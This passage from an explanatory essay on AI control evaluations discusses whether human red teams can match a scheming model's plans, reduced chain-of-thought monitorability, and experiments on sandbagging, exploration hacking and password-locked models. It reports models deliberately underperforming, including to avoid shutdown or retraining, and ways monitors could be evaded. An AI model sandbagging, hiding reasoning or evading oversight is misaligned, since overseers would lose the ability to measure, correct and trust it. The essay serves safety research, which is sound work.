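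This approach gives a tighter bound, but each affordance the evaluators remove adds a premise to the argument. If the red team may not see the description of the safeguards, the evaluators have to show that the model could not know or infer it either. Redwood's researchers suggest writing down many facts about the safeguards, training the model on a random selection and testing it on the rest. They warn that if only a few facts are critical, the model can feign ignorance of just those. Training may also lead the model to work out things it would not otherwise have known, in which case the test would overestimate what the model knows without that training.

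To limit the quality of the red team's plans, evaluators have to measure how well the model plans, which is difficult because there are few separate ideas to test. Shlegeris mentions some partial remedies. Evaluators could test the model on less important kinds of strategy, or on other problems that seem about as hard. They could also plot how planning ability grows across weaker models and extrapolate.

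An evaluation needs separate rules for the practice that an attack policy gets in training. Redwood's researchers suggest that a neutral party first train the model to follow attack instructions in general, and that the red team then only be allowed to choose the instructions. The attack policy would therefore get no practice with the red team's plan. The evaluators would have to make sure that the model could not recognise the red team's instructions and deliberately do badly on them. The researchers regard the general problem as unsolved.

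Capability measurements may not have to be perfect. A contributor to *On requiring very good capability evaluations*, an exchange on the online forum LessWrong, argues that evaluators only need to draw out as much ability as the model could draw out of itself, and that models might not be very good at this. The argument lowers the standard for elicitation, but it requires evaluators to estimate how well a model can draw out its own abilities.

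If the evaluators overestimate the model, the bound is still valid but looser, whereas if they underestimate it, R(model) may be higher than R(red) without any sign of this in the test results.

A simple calculation shows how much an underestimate can matter. Let q be the probability that the model has an ability that the evaluators have ruled out. Say the upper limit on the red team's success rate is 1 per cent with the matched affordances and 20 per cent with the full set. If the red team with the full set is competitive with any model the developer might have, then

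risk ≤ (1 − q) × 1% + q × 20%

With q at 5 per cent, the limit on the risk is 1.95 per cent, almost double the figure from the matched test alone. A developer that never ran the generous test has no basis for the 20 per cent and has to use 100 per cent instead, which raises the limit to 5.95 per cent. The chance of error also grows with the number of affordances the evaluators rule out. If they rule out five, each with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, q could be as high as 25 per cent, which would put the limit at 5.75 per cent even with the generous test.

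So it makes sense to run the generous test first. If the safeguards pass, the developer doesn't need to show what its model cannot do. Redwood's researchers would also restrict the red team only as needed, because conservative rules keep the evaluation simpler and more reliable. But after a failure, a developer might remove the red team's affordances one after another until the safeguards pass. A green team could prevent this by deciding, before anyone sees a red-team result, what evidence would justify each removal.

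Evidence that a model lacks an ability can also go out of date. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) tested one item from Shlegeris's list, the ability to act at a very low, steady rate, and found that larger and newer models were better at it.

### Experts who work in an unusual way

Matched affordances address cases where the red team is stronger than the model. The model could also have strengths that the red team lacks, and more time or information will not necessarily help people think of something that would never occur to a person. Redwood's researchers suggest approximating these strengths by giving only the red team access to experts who work in very atypical ways, such as people with an unconventional approach to computer security. These experts need not be better than others. The blue team designs its safeguards without their help, so the evaluation tests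 the safeguards against methods that their designers did not have in mind.

If the safeguards fail, the blue team has planned too heavily around familiar methods of attack. A pass is harder to interpret because a model's methods may be stranger than those of even unusual human experts.

Evaluators can similarly account for knowledge the model may be hiding. If they suspect that it knows of a weakness in common software but can't get it to reveal the weakness, they can build a comparable one into the imitation deployment and describe it to the attack policy. The test then measures what the model could do with such knowledge, whether or not it has any. The evaluators still have to guess what kind of knowledge the model might have.

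## Can people devise plans as good as the model's?

People choose the attack plan in a control evaluation, so a pass limits the risk only if they can plan about as well as a scheming model would. Nobody can watch a real scheming model plan, so Redwood's researchers base their argument on the conditions the red team and the model each have to work under.

Filan (2024), in *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, asked two of those researchers why a red team should be a match for an AI that may be smarter than its members. Their answers, together with Redwood's written work, amount to an argument with five premises:

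1. People have months to plan, while the model has little time to plan unobserved.
2. People can try a plan, see it fail and try again, while a model's first failed attempt may expose it.
3. People know the safeguards better than the model does.
4. A good plan depends on a few insights, which a clever person can find.
5. The model is not so much better than people at planning that it can overcome these disadvantages.

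If all five are true, the red team's best plan should be at least about as likely to succeed as the model's own.

The argument can hold even if some of its premises are false. If clever people can find near-optimal plans, no planner can do much better, so it hardly matters who had more time or information. Otherwise, people's better working conditions have to make up for whatever ability they lack compared with the model.

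Greenblatt also told Filan that a red team should look for the best plan that any AI could follow, rather than try to imitate an evil AI. Cryptographers similarly look for the best attack on a cipher without studying the psychology of spies.

### Months of planning against millions of copies

A red team can take notes, run experiments and argue about the results for months. A model that thinks only briefly between stretches of readable text has far less opportunity to plan this way, but a developer may run many copies of it. As an example of a large deployment, Redwood's researchers use 200 million tasks over six months, each of which would take a person about two hours. That is roughly 200,000 person-years of work. If the copies spent a thousandth of their effort on plotting, that would amount to 200 person-years, compared with ten for a red team of twenty over the same six months.

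The copies could not use most of that effort unless they could share their results. Without sharing, each copy would get only a thousandth of the two hours, or about seven seconds' worth of human thought, and the next would start again from nothing. Redwood's researchers therefore say developers must restrict what copies can pass on to one another. They want the copies to periodically write up their work in documents that people can check, and to have no shared long-term memory that people cannot read. Greenblatt said that without any restrictions on communication there would not be much hope.

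Isolation does not completely remove the advantage of having many copies. Suppose each task gives the model a one-in-ten-million chance of finding an excellent plan that a single copy could carry out. Over 200 million tasks, about twenty copies would find one. Those copies would have to recognise how good their plans were, and the copies with worse plans would have to hold back, since one clumsy attempt could expose them all. Copies of one model probably think alike, so the number of independent searches is much smaller than the number of tasks. Even so, a developer can't assume that the whole deployment plans no better than one planner with seven seconds to think.

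Filan doubted that a model would remain useful under such restrictions. He imagined doing his own research while other people rewrote all his notes. Shlegeris replied that few of a model's tasks give it a way to cause serious harm. He said a model could do the equivalent of a couple of months of mathematical research with little interference, as long as the developer took precautions with the finished paper. He agreed that this assumes the model isn't clever enough to do great damage just by writing about mathematics.

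### Trial and error

Shlegeris describes the danger as a model that does better on its first openly harmful attempt than the red team did after many. He thinks the red team could benefit greatly from repeated attempts, and he and Greenblatt stress that this advantage would remain even if the model could think unobserved for long periods. A model might still run small experiments during its ordinary work, but it would have to disguise their purpose, and Greenblatt expects that to be very difficult.

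A failed attempt sets a model back only if the developer reacts to it. Greenblatt's baseline is that a developer who catches a model scheming stops using it, tells the world and thinks carefully before resuming, though he admitted this might be too optimistic. If the developer instead repairs its safeguards and carries on, the model gets another attempt. Shlegeris notes in his Redwood Research essay on conservative assumptions that training data may include public reports of safety failures. A later model could then learn from an earlier one's mistakes.

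How much people benefit from practice depends on how closely the test resembles the deployment. If the two differ a lot, the red team may spend months perfecting a plan that works only in the test.

### Who knows the safeguards better

In 2024 Shlegeris told Filan that a model need not know the details of how its developer monitors it. His example was GPT-4, which could run code for users but could not find out about the security measures around it. In a later essay he takes more seriously the possibility that a model knows more than its developers suppose. Because of that possibility, evaluators usually give the red team a full description of the safeguards. At worst, the model then knows as much about the design as the red team does, and the red team still has more time and practice.

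However, the description contains only what the developers know. If the software has a flaw that nobody at the company has noticed, the red team will not learn about it from any document, and a model that is good at finding flaws may discover it first.

This objection has become stronger since 2024. That year, Shlegeris described an ability that would be extremely inconvenient but that he thought unlikely to appear by chance: writing, in one go, an attack on an unknown flaw in the Linux operating system that did not look odd to a weaker model checking it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra, says that with the right tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This falls short of Shlegeris's example, because work with tools over many steps gives overseers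 more to observe. But it suggests that people working unaided may know less about a system's weak points than the model does. The red team can have the same model search for flaws, though a scheming model could withhold some.

### A few insights

Shlegeris estimates that a very intelligent person can often find a near-optimal strategy in under an hour. If this is correct, then after months of work by a red team, R(red) would be close to R(worst) as far as planning is concerned, and even a brilliant model could gain little by planning better.

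If a person can find the plan in an hour, a model can presumably find it with an hour's worth of hidden thought, so the red team's extra months are almost no advantage. The red team would still tie with the model, which is all that competitiveness requires. Shlegeris thinks safeguards can add substantial safety even against a model capable of that much hidden thinking.

Showing that a plan is near-optimal is harder. In a simplified model of the contest, researchers can list the options and calculate the best one, but the calculation will miss any option they left out. Outside such models, they can call a plan near-optimal only in the sense that nobody has thought of a better one.

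A participant in *On requiring very good capability evaluations* argues that evaluators have lost if they fail to look for even one thing that the AI can get past them. On this view, they would need to be about 99.9 per cent sure, not 70 per cent sure, that the red team had caught everything.

A defender of control answers with a simplified case in which N strategies look equally good in advance and the red team finds and tests all but one. If the blue team has built general safeguards rather than just blocking the strategies it saw, those safeguards will very probably stop the remaining one too. Even if they don't, the working strategy can't be identified in advance, so the model has to pick one of the N and succeeds with probability 1/N, which is 5 per cent if there are twenty strategies.

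A 5 per cent risk would still exceed a 1 per cent limit, and the 5 per cent figure holds only if the model cannot tell which strategy the developer overlooked. If it can tell, it will choose that strategy every time. It might be able to, because the omission is unlikely to be random. People may have missed the strategy because it is not the kind of thing a person would think of.

### Methods unlike human ones

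Redwood's researchers call a method "far-from-human" if it is very different from anything people would do or think of. A model could have such a method even if it is worse than people at most things, because its strengths may be different from theirs.

They distinguish strange methods from inscrutable ones. A strange method is one that people would not have thought of but can understand once they see it, so the red team can then test it. An inscrutable method is one that people cannot explain even after studying it at length with good tools. In that case, the reviewers may fail along with the red team, because they could examine the harmful action and still approve it.

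Strange attack methods are a particular problem for a control evaluation because the blue team builds its safeguards around known threats and the red team attacks with known methods. If both teams overlook the same method, the safeguards do badly against it and the test does not show this.

The defender of control in the LessWrong exchange put the chance of such a problem at 10 to 20 per cent for the first AI systems useful enough to transform the economy or research. Suppose the red team's result limits the risk from a scheming model to 1 per cent if the problem is absent, and gives no limit if it is present. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an overall limit of 10.9 per cent at the lower estimate and 20.8 per cent at the higher. The true risk may be much lower, because a model with an unusual ability will not necessarily defeat the safeguards with it. But a developer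 that accepts the estimate cannot get the limit down to 1 per cent just by running more tests with human plans, and needs some other reason to think unfamiliar methods would fail.

Redwood's researchers give two reasons why people may be able to match the model's plans. First, having an unusual ability somewhere in the network is not enough, because the model must also be able to use it flexibly for its own ends. Second, the model can't rely on a lot of suspicious reasoning that overseers could read, which rules out some methods.

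Filan also worried that language models sometimes become good at something unexpectedly, as they did at writing limericks. Greenblatt called this one of the top five concerns about the approach, but as of 2024, he had seen few cases where a model suddenly gained an ability that mattered in the real world and was far beyond its other abilities. Shlegeris added that only a small and rather extreme set of abilities would let a model defeat its safeguards, so a model was unlikely to gain them by chance.

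The essay *The Problem*, which is much more pessimistic about advanced AI, also predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. The two sides disagree about how likely it is that planning against safeguards will be one of the superhuman skills. A single superhuman skill could be enough. Another participant in the LessWrong exchange makes a similar point about persuasion, saying that a model needs only one superhuman strategy in one dangerous situation and does not have to be better than people in every way.

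To locate the disagreement, the defender of control imagines a person with no lasting memory in the model's position, working under the same safeguards. If the red team could devise plans as good as that person's, the critic should say which difference between AIs and people would stop it from matching the model. The red team's advantages in time, practice and information seem sufficient to match a model with human-like abilities, so the critic's case has to rest on a specific ability that such a person would lack.

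### Why asking the model is not enough

The simplest way to find plans that people might miss is to ask the model for its best one. A plan it suggests may well be worth testing, and if it works better than the red team's own, R(red) goes up. But if the model offers nothing new, the evaluators have learned little, because it may have no better plan or may be withholding one.

Training cannot easily overcome this, since evaluators cannot reward an idea that the model never produces. Redwood's researchers therefore get their plans from people.

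One proposed test checks indirectly whether a model is likely to have better ideas than people. Evaluators train one copy of the model in another field until it discovers which strategies work there. They then see whether a second copy, without that training, can predict those strategies better than human experts. If it can't, the model is less likely to know of excellent plans that people have missed. Success would cast doubt on the premise that a clever person will find the important insights. A scheming model could deliberately do badly on this test, as on other tests of its abilities.

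### How much the model can plan unobserved

The premise about time holds only if the model cannot do much planning where nobody can see it. Greenblatt said this depends on how the model works. The longer it can think in a form that people cannot interpret, rather than in readable language, the more time it has to devise a better strategy than the red team's, which weakens the argument.

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* that in an ordinary transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, information passes through the layers from bottom to top and comes out as text. For a long piece of reasoning, the model writes some steps down and feeds them back through the layers, so overseers can read part of its reasoning.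 Balesni and colleagues expect scheming to be significantly easier to detect in a model that can reason only in readable language.

Models do some reasoning within a single pass through their layers, which leaves no text. In his essay, Shlegeris also considers models that conceal plans inside ordinary-looking text, which he thought fairly implausible, and models that reason at length in an internal form people cannot read. Long internal reasoning did not work very well when he wrote, but he thought it might one day, and that this would be particularly unfortunate for safety.

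In 2024, Greenblatt gave about a 60 per cent chance that AIs would come to reason in a much less interpretable way. He thought developers could cope by limiting how long a model can think before it has to put its results into words. But Redwood's researchers accept that control evaluations cannot give confident estimates of risk if useful AI systems need large, shared memories that people cannot read, and nobody can rule out that the systems use them for plotting. A red team would have no practical way to match how much planning such systems could do.

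### What OpenAI reported in 2026

OpenAI's statements about its own models bear directly on this condition. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper describing the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. In March 2026 the company published a more reassuring result. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks with simple instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, and that the models could not follow them reliably. Models with so little control over their written reasoning would presumably also struggle to keep a long plan out of it.

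Six months later, the findings were different. OpenAI says in the overview that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The trade publication Forkast reports that Sol scored 16.1 per cent on this kind of control and Astra scored 60.9 per cent. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's more detailed model card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in how far overseers can rely on the chain of thought.

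OpenAI says its evidence that models of this class could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which it told the model to do so. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card's distinction between these adversarial conditions and ordinary ones, in which testers do not interfere with what the model reveals. The card reports results for both, so the concern does not rest only on models following instructions to hide things. OpenAI also says it has seen no sign of Astra concealing its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may therefore be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

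If that is right, a model still could not work out a long and complicated strategy without leaving some trace. But Shlegeris argues that good strategies do not require such reasoning. The fewer insights a plan needs, the easier it is for people to find, and the less hidden reasoning a model needs to find it. So if developers believe that an hour's thought is enough to find a good strategy, a limit on long hidden reasoning should not reassure them much.

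Kahn reports that OpenAI used a technique called recurrent depth in part of Astra. Information passes through the same block of layers several times without the model writing any text between passes, so some of its reasoning never appears as text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable. Pachocki thought monitoring might become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to such design changes.

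Several of the safety experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets. Other companies may follow and go further, and they have a financial reason to. Kahn cites studies in which models of this type matched standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. The condition on unobserved planning may therefore become harder to meet.

None of this is evidence that Astra has planned anything against its safeguards, and OpenAI reports that it is better aligned than its predecessor. But the planning argument has to assume that the model would scheme, so the report of better alignment doesn't affect it. The important point for that argument is that developers now have less reason to assume that a model can plan only where they can see it.

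### The limit at superhuman ability

The argument's proponents do not claim that it works for every future AI. Redwood Research makes its case for "early transformatively useful AIs", and Greenblatt told Filan that control would be very unlikely to work against a model whose actions look fine to people after long and detailed review but have consequences nobody foresaw. He and Shlegeris have in mind systems of roughly human ability, perhaps better than people in some fields and worse in others. Shlegeris told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that anyone thinking about the long-term future of humanity is right to focus on AIs drastically more intelligent than people, but he claims that less powerful systems will come first and will already be dangerous.

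*The Problem*, however, argues that AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long, because developers can sometimes make an AI ten times larger simply by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas evolution could not enlarge the human brain so easily. If so, the planning argument may hold for one model but not for its successor.

A developer that relies on the argument needs to know when it has stopped applying. Redwood's researchers hope that superhuman skill would appear first in other fields. Training works best where a model gets plenty of clear feedback, and in at least some of those fields it should produce wildly superhuman performance that would be very difficult to hide. Greenblatt added in the interview that the most straightforward way for a model to become superhuman at something like finding software flaws is to understand software and the world extremely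 well, and that such a model would already have been very useful for other work.

The researchers also propose testing for the warning sign directly. Evaluators would choose a problem that people find very hard even with plenty of time, such as judging whether a recently settled mathematical claim is true, and train the model to answer in a single pass without writing anything down. If the model succeeded, it might be able to do things unobserved that the red team could not match.

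The hope would fail if a model became superhuman at defeating oversight before it became superhuman at anything else. The post discussed in the LessWrong exchange describes how this might happen. If a developer retrains and redeploys the model after every alarm, it may gradually select for models that perform well without setting off the alarm. The models would then get better at evading oversight, where the developer most needs a warning, and tests in mathematics or programming might not reveal the improvement.

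Warning signs in other fields would also come too late to be useful if abilities in all fields jumped together between one evaluation and the next. Redwood's researchers assume fairly steady progress and recommend running cheap tests often, so that developers notice an unexpected jump and pause for a full evaluation.

Finally, a developer could see the signs and not know how to interpret them. The same LessWrong post argues that language models already have a nearly superhuman understanding of the people who write the texts they read. If models are usually superhuman at something, a developer can't conclude from one more superhuman skill that human plans are no longer good enough. OpenAI responded to Astra's ability to find unknown flaws by strengthening its protections, but a skill so close to attacking safeguards might also be a reason to trust human red teams less. Developers would have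 to decide before testing which skills, and at what level, would count as a warning. Otherwise they will be tempted to explain each one away.

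## Can training bring out all that the model can do?

To carry out its plan, the red team trains a copy of the untrusted model, because people and weaker models would be inadequate substitutes. People could not handle thousands of requests at a model's speed, and if they could, the test would measure their skill instead of the model's. A weaker, trusted model would not sandbag, but it might fail at things the untrusted model can do easily.

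However, the copy may sandbag. Suppose a plan would succeed 3 per cent of the time if the model did its best, but the copy holds this down to 0.3 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, the safeguards meet it in the evaluation, although a real attack would succeed three times as often as allowed.

### Demonstrations and reward

The red team can train the copy on demonstrations, a method called supervised fine-tuning. People write good examples of the action they want on many different inputs, perhaps with help from AIs they trust, and training makes the model more likely to produce each example. The examples don't depend on what the model does, so it can't keep a skill out of training by not using it. But someone has to be able to write the examples, so if the model can do the job better than any person, human demonstrations may not bring out everything it can do.

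The red team can also train the model with reinforcement learning. The model makes its own attempts, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Evaluators only have to recognise success, which is often easier than producing it, so this method can bring out skills that none of them has. But it can strengthen only what the model tries. In one common version, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task and learns from the difference between each score and the group's average. If every attempt fails, the scores are all the same and the model learns nothing.

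If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model succeeds on 2 per cent of its attempts, about 15 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain a success that training can reinforce. If it succeeds on one attempt in a million, even 100,000 attempts have less than a 10 per cent chance of containing a success.

A model could keep p very small on purpose. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) defines exploration hacking as a model strategically altering what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result. In the simplest case, the model avoids every action that would earn a high reward. The evaluators then see flat scores, as they would if the model could not do the task.

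Redwood's researchers would combine the two methods by first training the copy on a large and varied set of expert demonstrations, then improving it by training on reward. During the reward stage, the red team would keep adding demonstrations made by slightly changing the model's own actions. These push the model to try things it may have been avoiding.

### Errors in both directions

Evaluators underestimate a model if it hides an ability, and overestimate it if their training teaches it a skill it lacked. Redwood Research's essay on conservative assumptions recommends different precautions for each error. To avoid underestimating the model, evaluators need tasks on which they can verify good performance, high-quality demonstrations, and a smooth path from what the model does now to what they want it to do. To avoid overestimating it, they need a wide range of tasks and a clear separation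 between training and test examples, so that the model cannot score well by memorising a few patterns.

The precautions can conflict, because extra demonstrations that overcome sandbagging may also teach the model something new. Only an underestimate of the model's ability can produce a false pass, so evaluators who want a reliable bound should err on the side of too much training.

The red team only has to do as well as a scheming model attempting its attack for the first time, not as well as the best possible training would allow. Suppose the model would succeed 2 per cent of the time on that first attempt, and perfect training would raise this to 10 per cent. A red team that trains the copy to succeed 4 per cent of the time has achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement, but R(red) is still above R(model).

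However, evaluators can't observe the 2 per cent. The model may also be better prepared than "first attempt" suggests, because its ordinary work gives it practice in many of the same skills.

### Why Redwood expects training to succeed

Redwood's case depends above all on the assumption that a model cannot resist learning from demonstrations. Supervised training measures the probability the model assigns to each example and changes the model to raise it. To resist, the model would have to keep assigning the examples lower probabilities than it could, even as training changed the parts of it responsible for the resistance. Researchers call this gradient hacking. Redwood's researchers think evaluators might be able to test for this ability if it develops gradually. But the tests would also use supervised training, so they would fail on a model that could already resist it.

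If the assumption holds, a model takes a risk whenever it avoids an action, because the action may appear in a demonstration. If the red team uses 30,000 demonstrations, and each has a 0.01 per cent chance of containing an action the model has been avoiding, the chance that none of them does is only about 5 per cent. To raise that to 50 per cent, the model would have to reduce the chance per demonstration to about one in 43,000.

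When a demonstration contains such an action, training on it makes the model more likely to take that action and others like it. The model then tries these actions during the reward stage, and reward strengthens them further. This works only if the actions are similar enough for learning to spread between them, and if they earn a reward when the model tries them.

The calculation covers only actions that people might demonstrate. A model that is confident nobody will demonstrate a particular method can avoid it at no risk. Redwood's researchers accept that this makes methods very unlike human ones harder to elicit. Rewarding gradual progress may also work less well, because people may not recognise the early steps towards a method they have never seen.

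People can also spend months improving the demonstrations, while the model must decide whether to try an action as it produces its answer. Redwood's researchers think good enough demonstrations might even make reward unnecessary.

Finally, the red team can try one training method after another and keep whatever raises the attack success rate. It does not need to know why a method works or whether the model was sandbagging. It does need a reliable way to tell successful attacks from failures, and it must want to raise the success rate.

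### Password-locked models

With a real sandbagger, researchers could not tell whether they had recovered everything, because they would not know what it was hiding. They therefore hide a known ability on purpose and try to recover it. In early experiments for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models with about seven billion parameters to imitate much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. They then trained the models without the password, trying to match their performance with it.

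On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked models learned to outperform it but often fell well short of the target, and more demonstrations did not fix this.

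Training with reward alone was less reliable. It recovered most of the programming ability because the locked model still solved some problems, which training could build on. It recovered much less of the mathematical ability because the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so rarely found a good solution. It could not unlock a model that had learned to produce random text.

These locks were probably easier to undo than real sandbagging would be. The researchers had trained the models both to do the tasks well and to hide the ability, which may have made the skill unusually easy to bring out. They also added the lock late, to models that already had most of their abilities. When they trained much smaller models with the lock from the start, unlocking took two to four times as much data, though the total was still small.

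### The UK auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest involving researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team built five models, and a team of auditors tried to identify which were sandbagging. Cedar, which had 70 billion parameters, imitated a model with 8 billion across many kinds of task unless it received a password. Oak hid its ability only on a set of computer-security exercises. The other three were honest, though the builders gave two of them odd habits to confuse the auditors.

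The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They judged one of the five models correctly. They reported that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

They then had another 80 person-hours, and this time they could also train the models. They trained Cedar on a single correct solution, written by a stronger model, and its scores rose so sharply that they identified it as a sandbagger. They still judged only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time before training Oak on the security exercises. When the researchers did that training after the game, one demonstration raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

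The auditors could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging, but a single demonstration of the right task undid the sandbagging in both cases. This is encouraging for control evaluations because a red team needs to bring out the ability but does not need to know whether the model was hiding it.

Training also raised some scores beyond what the models could originally do. Oak's password showed that it had been hiding only 13 points of ability on the security exercises, but training raised its score by nearly three times that much. Some honest models improved by about 10 points on reasoning or science questions. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100 per cent, because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration. An attack policy could similarly look too strong if its test tasks were too similar to its training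 tasks.

The effect of training depended on the choice of demonstration. After training on one science question, Cedar improved by 17 points on the security exercises and 41 points at noughts and crosses. Oak hardly improved on the security exercises when the demonstrations came from tasks on which it was not sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on one subject often unlocked others, but the model was mostly hiding its ability in those subjects too. Training on a subject they had not locked had little effect. This suggests that a red team should train the model on demonstrations of the attack itself. Practice at ordinary programming may not improve a skill that the model hides only when playing the attacker.

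Taylor and colleagues think real sandbagging could be either easier or harder to deal with than the sandbagging in their experiment. A real sandbagger might have to reason about when and how to underperform where auditors could notice, whereas their models had learned this directly. But a model that sandbags to serve its own goals could adapt to the evaluators' methods, so its sandbagging may be harder to remove than a password lock. The experiment also had only one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice game, which is too few to give a reliable success rate for any method.

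### Models that resist reward

Jang and colleagues set out to build models that would keep underperforming even when training rewarded them for doing well. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to underperform on AI research and biology tasks, and then rewarded it for doing well.

Training with rewards restored the model's normal performance on a programming task within 100 steps when the researchers had only instructed it to underperform, but its performance stayed low for more than 500 steps when they had trained it to do so. On multiple-choice biology questions, one such trained model rose from 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing, to over 50 per cent. Another, trained to underperform in a different way, did not improve.

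The researchers also made models that held back only when they saw signs of an evaluation. On programming tasks, one passed about 65 per cent of the tests ordinarily but about 20 per cent when such signs were present. Reward made little difference to a strongly trained version, but a weakly trained one improved to two or three times its starting level. In a biology test with a search tool, the model got better at ordinary questions and worse at those marked as an evaluation, even though the researchers rewarded correct answers to both.

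Training on demonstrations undid the sandbagging in both cases. Accuracy on the marked biology questions rose from 80 to 98 per cent after ten training steps. The programming model returned to its normal level after about 100 steps on quality-filtered examples from a model with only 4 billion parameters. The researchers describe this as a basic check, because evaluators might not have full demonstrations of the task in a real case.

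The experiments show that a model can resist training by reward, at least with the one training method and one model family tested. The researchers had trained the resistance in, so the experiments do not show that a model could learn it by itself. Larger models might hide their abilities more skilfully. Jang and colleagues also found that resistance was harder when a task had many separate tests, because failed attempts still passed different numbers of tests and so received different rewards. Evaluators can therefore make resistance harder by giving partial credit wherever they can define it.

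None of the studies so far tests Redwood's main assumption. The researchers gave their models a habit of underperforming, but no goal of protecting that habit from demonstrations. Their results show that training on demonstrations can recover an ability hidden in this way, but are much weaker evidence that it would work on a model trying to resist the training.

### Supervisors weaker than the model

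Red teams may also have to train a model that is better at the task than they are. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tests this problem on hard mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. The researchers trained models to sandbag, then tried to undo it with supervisors that could not fully check the answers. According to the summary published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, demonstrations and reward together could reliably recover the hidden performance, but neither could do so alone. Models trained only on reward almost always learned to exploit flaws in the scoring, and demonstrations by themselves were not enough when the supervisor was much weaker than the model.

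The method worked only if the models could not distinguish training from deployment. Otherwise they could perform well in training and return to sandbagging afterwards. A control evaluation has a similar weakness, because an attack policy that recognised the final test could do badly there after doing well in training. The evaluators would see its success rate drop, but the same drop happens when a model has merely memorised its training tasks.

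The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally...* points out that the tasks were short and had a single step. In longer work, a model has many more chances to make small mistakes that look honest, and these add up. If an attack has five steps and the model can do each one 90 per cent of the time, the attack succeeds 59 per cent of the time. If the model lowers its reliability to 70 per cent on each step, the attack succeeds only 17 per cent of the time, although no single step looks very suspicious.

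The Decoder also notes that the researchers had created the sandbagging with narrow training, so it may have been more superficial than anything a model would develop by itself. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, a post on LessWrong, describes a misleading result from another artificial case, in which some models sandbagged because their system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, told them to. Training recovered their performance only by making them worse at following the system prompt, so the same training might do nothing for a model that sandbagged for reasons of its own.

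The same researchers had trouble training sandbaggers that could withstand even weak countermeasures. This is only mildly reassuring. Redwood's researchers expect that training a model to avoid exploring will usually be harder than eliciting enough ability from a real schemer, so failing to build a resistant model does not show that one could never arise. Models deliberately trained to sandbag may also become harder to unlock. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) warns that understanding how sandbagging works could help auditors recover hidden abilities, but could also help someone train a model to resist auditors.

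### Could current models do this unaided?

Jang and colleagues also tested whether leading models would hold back without special training. They told each model that it was undergoing reinforcement learning and that showing dangerous abilities would lead to shutdown or retraining, then varied how much guidance they added. With the fullest guidance, which included a strategy for underperforming, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and by about 45 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the least guidance, most models either answered honestly or withheld information because it seemed dangerous, and did not appear to be trying to influence their training.

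In a further test, twelve models had to discover the facts about their training from files they came across while working. Another model judged their reasoning and classed 23.3 per cent of the trials as exploration hacking when the files contained full information, and 17.9 per cent when they contained the least. The researchers conclude that current models do not do this spontaneously. The 17.9 per cent figure seems high for that conclusion, although even those files gave the models some information about training, and the count depends on how the judging model interpreted the other models' motives. Neither test trained the models, so neither shows whether the behaviour would survive training.

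For a control evaluation, whether current models could hold back successfully matters more than whether they are inclined to. They would have to recognise that they were in training, work out which actions to avoid, and keep avoiding them consistently as training changed them. In the experiment with the files, many models reasoned about the situation but did not underperform.

Redwood's researchers suggest testing the ability directly by training a copy of the model to avoid exploring in several fields, then checking whether it can also do so in a new one. If the copy cannot learn to avoid exploring even on tasks like those in its training, the original model is less likely to manage it without that training.

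They also suggest comparing the model's scores with the trend across smaller models. To escape notice, a sandbagger would have to predict the score evaluators expect on each of many tasks and then match it. But a score below the trend does not prove sandbagging. In the UK game, the auditors were 95 per cent confident that one of the honest models was sandbagging, partly because they had expected it to be more capable than it was. The builders had made this small model look bigger by adding layers that did nothing.

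## What comparisons of human red teams and AI systems have found

A direct test of red-team competitiveness would set a red team and a model known to be scheming against the same safeguards, then compare how often each succeeded. Nobody has identified such a model, and one that recognised the test might hold back anyway. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes mostly from contests in which people and AI systems attempted the same task, such as misleading an AI agent, changing someone's opinion or breaking into a computer network. The AI systems in these contests were following instructions, so the results measure ability rather than any tendency to scheme.

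In a control evaluation, people choose the plan and a trained copy of the model executes it. The assumption can still hold if AI systems execute plans better than people, as long as training brings out the copy's full ability. But if AI systems plan better than people, the assumption is in doubt, because the red team's plans may be worse than the model's own. How much each contest's result counts against the assumption therefore depends on whether the contest measured planning or execution.

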